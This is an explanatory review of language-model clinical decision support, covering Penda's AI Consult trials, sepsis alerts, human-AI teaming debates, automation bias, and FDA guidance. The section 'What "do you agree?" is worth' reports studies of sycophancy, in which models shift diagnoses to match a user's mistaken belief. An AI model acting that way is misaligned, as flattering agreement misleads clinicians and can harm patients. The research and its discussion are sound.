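The error rates in the middle columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The reductions for diagnosis and treatment remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics.

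These are useful improvements, but the physician raters judged that about half of the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

The raters also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their typical note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer would appear to have improved. This could explain much of the gain in history-taking, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, because shorter notes record prescriptions too.

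Patients did not report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, selected the physician raters, and employed several of the authors. Blinding the raters to the groups protects against some bias, but an independent trial was still desirable.

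### Getting clinicians to act on a red warning

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who could not.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found several reasons. The software had slowed as more people used it, so warnings arrived late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians to complete the record during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how the tool had helped them. Managers also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers.

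By the end, the rate had fallen to about 20% in the AI group and was still about 40% in the other group. Among the least responsive clinicians, however, it rose again towards the end.

The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and feedback, and the timing supports this explanation. But these changes in effect are less certain than the fall in unresolved warnings. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives P = .07 for the change in treatment and .18 for the change in diagnosis. The reduction in testing errors became slightly smaller. The faster software also arrived around the same time as the coaching, so nobody can separate their effects.

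A target based on red warnings is risky because clinicians can clear a warning without improving the treatment, by rewording the note until GPT-4o no longer flags it. Some warnings were also wrong. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient vomited everything and could not keep medicine down. To leave no red warnings uncleared, clinicians would have to give in to incorrect ones like this.

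Still, treatment errors were more common when the warning was more severe. Physicians found them in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Red warnings therefore deserve attention, but a green tick is weak reassurance. Korom and colleagues did not test whether the tick made clinicians less careful.

Clinicians in the AI group also came to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check in any category came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group hardly changed. The researchers conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. This is probably at least partly true, but they may also have learned what the software expected them to write down. Taking the tool away for a few weeks would help show how much of the improvement was lasting skill.

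### The randomized trial of patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a more independent trial began in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

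The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in followed up by phone on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

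The raw figures slightly favour the comparison group, but the adjusted ones favour AI Consult. The two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than others, the raw totals are misleading. The adjustment is sensible, but a result that changes direction because of it needs confirmation.

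The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. If failures fell in proportion to the 13% reduction in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found, there would be about three fewer per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate was five fewer per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so the result is consistent with a benefit of that size or no benefit. Under the trial's assumptions about how similar each clinician's patients are, reliably detecting even a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients.

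Some of the comparison group had probably been using AI Consult until the week before. If they had learned from it to avoid mistakes, as Korom and colleagues believe, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller than the difference between clinicians who used the tool every day and clinicians who had never seen it.

The Kenyan physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), is based on such ratings and is more positive than the main result supports. More direct checks of decisions showed no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria medicines, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or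 malnutrition, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

AI Consult seemed to add little time or expense. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although visits in the earlier study had been about three minutes longer with the tool. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

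The physicians then looked closely at 1,000 red warnings:

| | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed all of the advice | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed part of it | 57.3% |
| Clinician followed none of it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's response justified, in the physicians' opinion | 28.4% |

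Most of the advice was good, so the main problem was under-reliance, and outright refusal accounts for only part of it. The physicians considered 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. In at least 484 cases, a clinician accepted some or all of the advice and still responded badly in the physicians' view. Adapting a recommendation looked like good judgement in the sepsis study, but at Penda it often seems to have meant leaving out something important.

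The trial added no incentives for using AI Consult, whereas Penda's managers had coached and ranked clinicians during the earlier rollout. More coaching might therefore have produced a larger effect. Warnings that clinicians follow only under pressure may also require too much work for a short visit. A trial could test the effect of coaching by giving every clinician AI Consult and randomly assigning only some of them to coaching.

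That design may also be the most practical one at Penda. Korom told TIME after the first study that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Even if every clinician has them, researchers can vary how the warnings appear, for example by comparing GPT-4o's explanation with a fixed one-line message that names the same problem.

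## Whether the system should be treated as a team member

People disagree about whether AI Consult, which reads every Penda clinician's notes and warns of mistakes, is a member of the team. A person who did the same work plainly would be. The answer affects how hospitals train their staff and whom they blame when the advice is wrong.

### Five things colleagues do for each other

Good colleagues share a goal, know who knows what, speak up when something worries them, notice one another's mistakes and take responsibility for their own. Language-model systems are much better at some of these things than at others.

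A team's goal can change at the bedside. If the hypothetical patient with gastrointestinal bleeding says she does not want surgery under any circumstances, everyone in the room adjusts the plan. The system follows the aims its developers and the hospital wrote into its instructions, and it may keep recommending surgery until someone enters what she said.

Psychologists call a group's shared sense of who knows what its transactive memory. A doctor relies on it when asking the pharmacist about a drug interaction or the night nurse about a patient's confusion. People also need to know what information the software has. The Yale participants typed in results that GutGPT had already loaded because they didn't know it had them. The software, in turn, has no information about the nurse's recent conversation with the patient's daughter. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests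 that AI could keep track of people's expertise and past decisions, which would be useful on a ward where staff change every shift.

A language model can interrupt clinicians with warnings, as AI Consult does, but a chatbot that only answers questions cannot. Even so, a model's warning is easier to ignore than a person's. A clinician can acknowledge a red warning box and carry on, but a nurse whose warning is ignored can explain it differently, refuse to give the drug or telephone a consultant.

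Language models are most like a good colleague when they detect mistakes. Physicians judged about 92% of AI Consult's red warnings safe and appropriate. But the software can check only what people have entered, and Penda's first version sometimes endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the notes.

No current system can be held accountable for its mistakes, because a language model cannot lose a licence or explain to a family what went wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI does none of these. Philosophers may dispute parts of this argument, but the practical problem of accountability does not depend on it.

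### A second pair of eyes

Some clinicians describe software as a partner. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed American hospital. All of them used TREWS, a predictive model that monitors electronic records for signs of sepsis and raises alerts. It does not use a language model.

The clinicians called TREWS a "second pair of eyes" that drew their attention to patients who were getting worse. It also helped emergency staff decide whom to see next and prompted time-sensitive treatments. Few of the clinicians could explain how it differed from the simpler alert it replaced, and some thought it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They still trusted it, because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, heard colleagues recommend it and asked its developers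 questions.

Physicians did not treat the system as an equal. They said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them, and that they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed. The interviews cannot show whether this belief about themselves was true. Several were less confident that other people would do the same, and one had seen colleagues let a tool direct them and "stop assessing".

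Later figures from five hospitals suggest that "partner" overstates TREWS's role. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in two years. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those. A doctor who was wrong about sepsis three times out of five would soon lose the team's confidence, but an alert can be wrong that often and still be useful, because checking it takes little effort and missing sepsis can be fatal. The hospital had also set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians usually had something to verify at the bedside.

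Henry and colleagues studied one hospital with unusually high use of its system, and did their interviews in 2018 and 2019. Their findings support giving software a defined job that clinicians can check, but give weaker support for calling it a colleague, because the clinicians made every decision themselves.

### Speaking up in intensive care

In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed what teams did in a Swiss experiment instead of asking them about it. They put 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses into 45 teams of four, and each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a life-threatening condition. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, which every participant had used for at least six months.

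An observer coded 9,850 events in the videos, such as asking a colleague for information, searching the ventilator's screens, proposing a diagnosis or voicing a doubt. The researchers then tested whether one kind of event directly followed another more often than expected by chance. In the table, a value above 1.96 means significantly more often, and one below −1.96 significantly less often.

| Sequence of events | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
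|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then proposed a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator were more likely to object to the plan or offer a new idea. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that contradicting a senior doctor is less frightening when the evidence comes from a machine, because the speaker risks less embarrassment.

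The experiment did not test this idea. Every team had the ventilator, and the better teams consulted it no more often than the others (16 times in 20 minutes against 19, a difference that could be due to chance). They may have been better at using what they read. A rough comparison of the values in the table supports a real difference between better and worse teams for doubts (P ≈ .003) but not for new diagnoses (P ≈ .30). The values for colleagues may be negative simply because people often ask several questions in a row, which leaves less room for a diagnosis or an objection to come next.

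A ventilator is also a poor comparison for a chatbot. In one of the published examples, a team member disputes a diagnosis by pointing to the patient's breathing volumes on the screen, where everyone present could see them. A nervous nurse could cite a paragraph from a language model in the same way, but her colleagues could not check it at a glance.

Bienefeld and colleagues also caution that people who learn to "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing doubts based on their own observations, which are just as valuable and which no machine will raise for them.

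### Tool or teammate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to drop the word "teammate". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes his view that the word leads designers to imitate human social behavior and obscures who is responsible. He prefers "supertool", meaning a powerful appliance that behaves predictably and stays under a person's control.

Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that calling AI a collaborator gives it credit for other people's judgements. Ordinary software involves a toolmaker and a user, but AI usually also depends on people who label examples for it to learn from, often for very low pay. In medicine, these people have included radiologists and oncologists. The argument is mainly about fairness, but it also matters clinically because advice that came from people may have their blind spots. A clinician in Henry and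 colleagues' study also connected using such a tool with relying on the people behind it: "I'm applying the judgment of the creators of that tool."

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), an article presented by the University of Bonn's research centre CASSIS, the philosophers Katie Evans and Scott Robbins and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson also question calling such systems "co-workers". A product that a company designs and sells is not a peer in the usual sense.

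Those who defend calling the system a team member reply that critics have confused two ideas. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), the defenders want a machine that works with people on a shared problem, not one that imitates a person. This reply is fair, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, is consistent with it. It found that teams did better when they used the differences between people and AI than when they tried to reproduce human teamwork.

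However, the reply makes "teammate" a very loose term. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) compared experiments with the usual definition of a human-AI team, which requires that people and AI depend on each other and have complementary abilities, and that the people regard the AI as a teammate. Some of the experiments fitted this definition poorly, and features of the team as a whole did not distinguish teammates from tools.

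Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026), in *The AI Colleague*, offer the most careful defence of treating the system as a team member. They accept that AI has no understanding, licence or accountability, and use "colleague" only as a teaching device. They argue that a language model's sentences, unlike a monitor's beeps, enter a discussion much as a person's would, and that somebody can end an argument with "the algorithm says". Training that treats the software as one doctor's private instrument will not prepare the rest of the team for this. Their more precise term is "consequential participant", and they think the metaphor is worth using only if it makes AI easier to question.

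That condition is hard to meet if the system is called a "colleague", because the word normally invites trust and courtesy. A hospital can get the benefits without using the word by training whole teams to work with the software and describing it as a source of advice. The team's procedures then include the system, but it has no vote and no share of the responsibility. Nobody has compared the two descriptions in a clinical trial, so their effect on decisions is unknown, and most of the risks that follow would exist under either description.

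### Juniors who stop asking seniors

The Yale students who called GutGPT an "attending" ranked it above themselves. A junior doctor who does the same may stop consulting the real attending, who can examine the patient and teach as well as advise.

*The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making* provides a little evidence from wrist injuries, using an AI tool that was not a language model. Physicians with the tool reached a diagnosis without a CT scan or a senior doctor's help in 75% of cases, compared with 52% without it. They asked a senior doctor in 11% of cases, compared with 21% without the tool, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Their diagnoses were correct slightly more often, so the independence seems to have done no harm here. Patients get an answer sooner and senior doctors are interrupted less. Anything trainees lose by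 consulting senior doctors less often would show up only over years.

Clinicians can also use the system without deferring to it. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically said they listed possible diagnoses themselves before using a language model to test the list. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews cannot show how often they did this, but a supervisor could teach and observe the habit.

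Concern for their reputation may discourage clinicians from treating the system as a team member. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to read one of three versions of a story about a physician treating a patient with diabetes.

| Physician in the story | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Overall competence (1 to 7) |
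|---|---|---|
| Did not use generative AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used it to check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used it as the main aid to the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Relying mainly on AI lowered the physician's skill rating by 2.1 points, a large drop of about one and a half standard deviations. Presenting the AI as a check reduced that drop by only slightly more than half. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessment (4.3 out of 7) and a version customised for their institution as more useful (5.0).

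Members of the public react in the same direction, though less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 American adults rated a physician's competence 3.85 when nobody mentioned AI and 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis. Even using it for administration lowered the rating to 3.71.

The Johns Hopkins participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 people, who answered in August and September 2024, when fewer doctors used these tools. A short story also gives readers little besides AI use to judge a physician by, whereas people in a real department know whether a colleague is any good. Still, a junior doctor who expects to look less competent for using a chatbot has a reason to consult one privately and present its idea as their own. The rest of the team would then have no reason to check the idea for the errors that language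 models make. Open use by senior doctors would probably do more to prevent this than a policy requiring disclosure.

### Less talk around the screen

The Finnish students who read ChatGPT's replies in silence are the clearest clinical example of a screen replacing discussion. Shaikh and Eppich see this as a general pattern in which people on teams with AI keep to brief exchanges about the task and stop elaborating on what they know. They cite research on creative work under time pressure, which is only indirect evidence about hospitals.

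Yet software does not necessarily stop people from speaking up. The better Swiss teams often voiced doubts straight after consulting the ventilator, and online groups that received messages from GPT-5 exchanged as many messages as groups without it. The effect may depend mainly on whether the screen gives the team something short to discuss or a long answer that one person has to read. A team can have that person say the main point aloud, although nobody seems to have tested whether this restores the discussion.

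### Does a second person catch the errors?

Working in a team may not protect clinicians against bad advice from the system. In research on flying, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000) found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid had missed, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs. They kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

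On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either.

The pairs missed far more events than two people watching independently should have. If each person misses 31% of such events, both should miss only 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6% of them. The pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement of that size, but it could have overlooked a smaller one.

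However, the second student, who acted as co-pilot, had to do 75 multiplication problems as well as keep watch, and only the pilot could press the buttons. This makes the experiment a harsh test of teamwork, but perhaps a realistic one, since the second doctor in an emergency department also has other work.

One explanation is that people watch less carefully when they think somebody or something else is watching. In another experiment in the report, students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Those who felt that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. On a ward, the doctor may assume that the nurse has checked the chatbot's dose, while the nurse assumes that the doctor checked it before prescribing.

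Students who received a specific explanation of automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions from the aid, compared with 3.84 for students who received ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed. Telling students that they must verify everything the aid told them did not significantly reduce errors, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each of its instructions.

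A sense of personal responsibility may help too, but it is hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots flying simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect. When the researchers looked back through the data, however, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more inclined to say they feel accountable.

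All this evidence comes from flight tasks with simple alerts, where a glance at a gauge would have exposed the error. Checking a language model's advice about a patient takes longer, so there is little reason to expect two clinicians to do better without clearly dividing the work.

### What "do you agree?" is worth

The Yale team invited sycophancy when it asked GutGPT "do you agree?" about the team's plan to send a patient home. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to give answers that fit the user's stated beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

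*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) used simulated consultations in which a patient pressed a mistaken belief on the model for three turns. Models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when the belief closely resembled the correct diagnosis. Sometimes a model changed its leading diagnosis without adopting the patient's belief. With the closest wrong beliefs, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but switched to the patient's in only 15.7%. Because the study tested repeated pressure from patients, the figures do not show how a model would respond to one question from a doctor, whose opinion might well carry more weight.

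A short calculation, using invented figures for the system's answers, shows how much a leading question can matter. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that discharge is safe.

| | Asked without hearing the plan | Asked "do you agree?" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports discharge when it is safe | 80% | 95% |
| Supports discharge when it is unsafe | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that discharge is safe after a yes | 90% | 79% |
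| Chance that discharge is safe after a no | 37% | 23% |

The doctor's starting odds are 7 to 3. A yes multiplies those odds by the figure in the first row divided by the figure in the second. Without the plan, the multiplier is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which gives odds of 28 to 3, or a probability of 90%. With the leading question, it is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, which gives 79%. A doctor who treats the yes to the leading question as if it were independent will believe the risk of a mistake is 10% when it is really 21%.

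The last row is more encouraging. When a system tends to agree with its users, disagreement is rare and deserves extra attention. If its answer contradicts the one suggested by a team's leading question, the team should stop and find out why.

The same problem arises without sycophancy when the doctor and the system rely on the same evidence. If both base a reassuring conclusion on one normal haemoglobin result, and the laboratory mixed up the samples, their agreement adds nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat overlapping evidence as separate and so count the shared part twice. They still benefit from AI when the overlap is small. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to ask what the system's answer was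 based on before counting it as support.

Asking a neutral question before revealing the plan should help, and so should starting a new conversation, which removes earlier hints. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, an article for clinicians, recommends asking the same question in two ways to check whether the reasoning stays consistent. A changed answer is a useful warning, but the model can also give the same wrong answer both times.

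No particular wording is known to be best. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, using four versions that varied who was speaking and how anxious they sounded. The models' recommendations shifted in different ways, and no version consistently brought a model closer to the experts' decisions.

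### Who answers for the decision

Most writers leave responsibility with the clinician. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 13 papers that took this position. Two others pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly influence the decision, while the clinician still answers for it.

Doctors seem to accept responsibility for decisions made with AI, but with some unease. In *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, most of those interviewed thought responsibility stayed with the doctors and their team, though some thought developers, or whoever recommends or imposes the tool, might share it. There was also concern that future doctors would feel less responsible for decisions they made with AI.

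Calling the system a team member makes responsibility less clear, because it suggests that the system can be at fault when only the people on the team can answer for its errors. But blaming only the clinician is unfair when the clinician could not have discovered the error. A doctor who misapplies a guideline that a chatbot quoted correctly should answer for the mistake, but the hospital should be responsible if it loaded an outdated guideline under the current one's title. Holding clinicians responsible therefore makes sense only to the extent that they can examine the basis for the advice.

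### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

American regulation uses a similar test for a different purpose. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

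The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as an electrocardiogram trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Finally, it must enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. For this last condition, the FDA recommends that clinicians be able to see:

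- what the software is for, and which users and patients its developers intended;
- what patient information it needs, how to obtain that information and how good it must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- anything about this particular patient that affects the advice, including missing or unexpected values.

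The sources should be identifiable, for example by a guideline's date or version. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians, and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available.

A chatbot that quotes a dated guideline passage and lists the results it used could let clinicians check much of the basis for its answer. An answer that a language model composes from its general training is harder to check, because the clinician has no particular passage or study to inspect. If the model writes a rationale afterwards, the clinician has to check that too.

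The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A tool that advises on emergency treatment for the bleeding patient would therefore probably count as a medical device. The hospital could still use it, but the FDA would oversee it.

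The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers what developers should make available rather than what clinicians should read. This matters because people given citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked them for only about 10% of answers. It will also become harder to argue that clinicians should rely primarily on their own judgement if systems keep outperforming them on difficult cases. Clinicians would still need to be able to review a system's recommendations, because that is how they find the cases in which it is wrong.

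### Rules a team can use

Several of these problems need agreed habits more than better software. Few of the obvious rules have been tested, and some that seemed sensible worked poorly when tried.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record your own assessment before reading the system's | Tested with physicians working alone. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between this order and the reverse |
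| Teach staff about automation bias and its two kinds of error | Tested with students on a flight task. They followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events |
| Tell staff that they must verify the advice, or display a reminder | Tested in the same experiment, with no significant effect |
| Have a second person watch too | Tested in the same experiment, with no significant effect |
| Ask an open question before revealing your plan | Not tested as a team rule, though research on sycophancy supports it |
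| Name one person to check the advice against its source and the patient | Not tested |
| Read the main point aloud and ask who disagrees | Not tested |
| Raise a concern about the advice twice, then call somebody senior | Existing safety training teaches this for concerns about people's plans. Yuh and colleagues propose extending it to AI |
| Agree before the shift what the system can and cannot see | Proposed by Shaikh and Eppich, not tested |
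| Record who accepted or rejected important advice, and why | Proposed by Yuh and colleagues, not tested |

For the bleeding patient, the untested rules might work like this. At the start of the shift, the senior doctor reminds everyone that the chatbot can read laboratory results but not the nurses' handwritten observations. When the patient arrives, the junior doctor writes "observe overnight" and then asks the chatbot what the guideline recommends, without mentioning that plan. The chatbot recommends discharge. The junior doctor reads out the recommendation and the reason for it, and the senior doctor asks whether anyone disagrees. The nurse says the patient nearly fainted on the way to the toilet. She has also agreed to check the chatbot's information, so she looks at which blood pressure it used and finds that the reading is three hours old.

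This takes perhaps a minute or two, which is reasonable for a discharge decision but too long during a cardiac arrest. A resuscitation team might keep only two of the steps, naming a checker and voicing objections aloud.

The rule about recording an assessment first is worth keeping despite the inconclusive trial, because it takes little effort and lets the team see later whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Naming a checker looks like the best candidate for a new trial. Unlike the failed instruction to verify, it gives the job to one person, which should make it harder for each member to assume that another has done it. Researchers could give simulated teams the same chatbot with a few planted errors, assign a checker in half the teams and count how many errors reach the patient.
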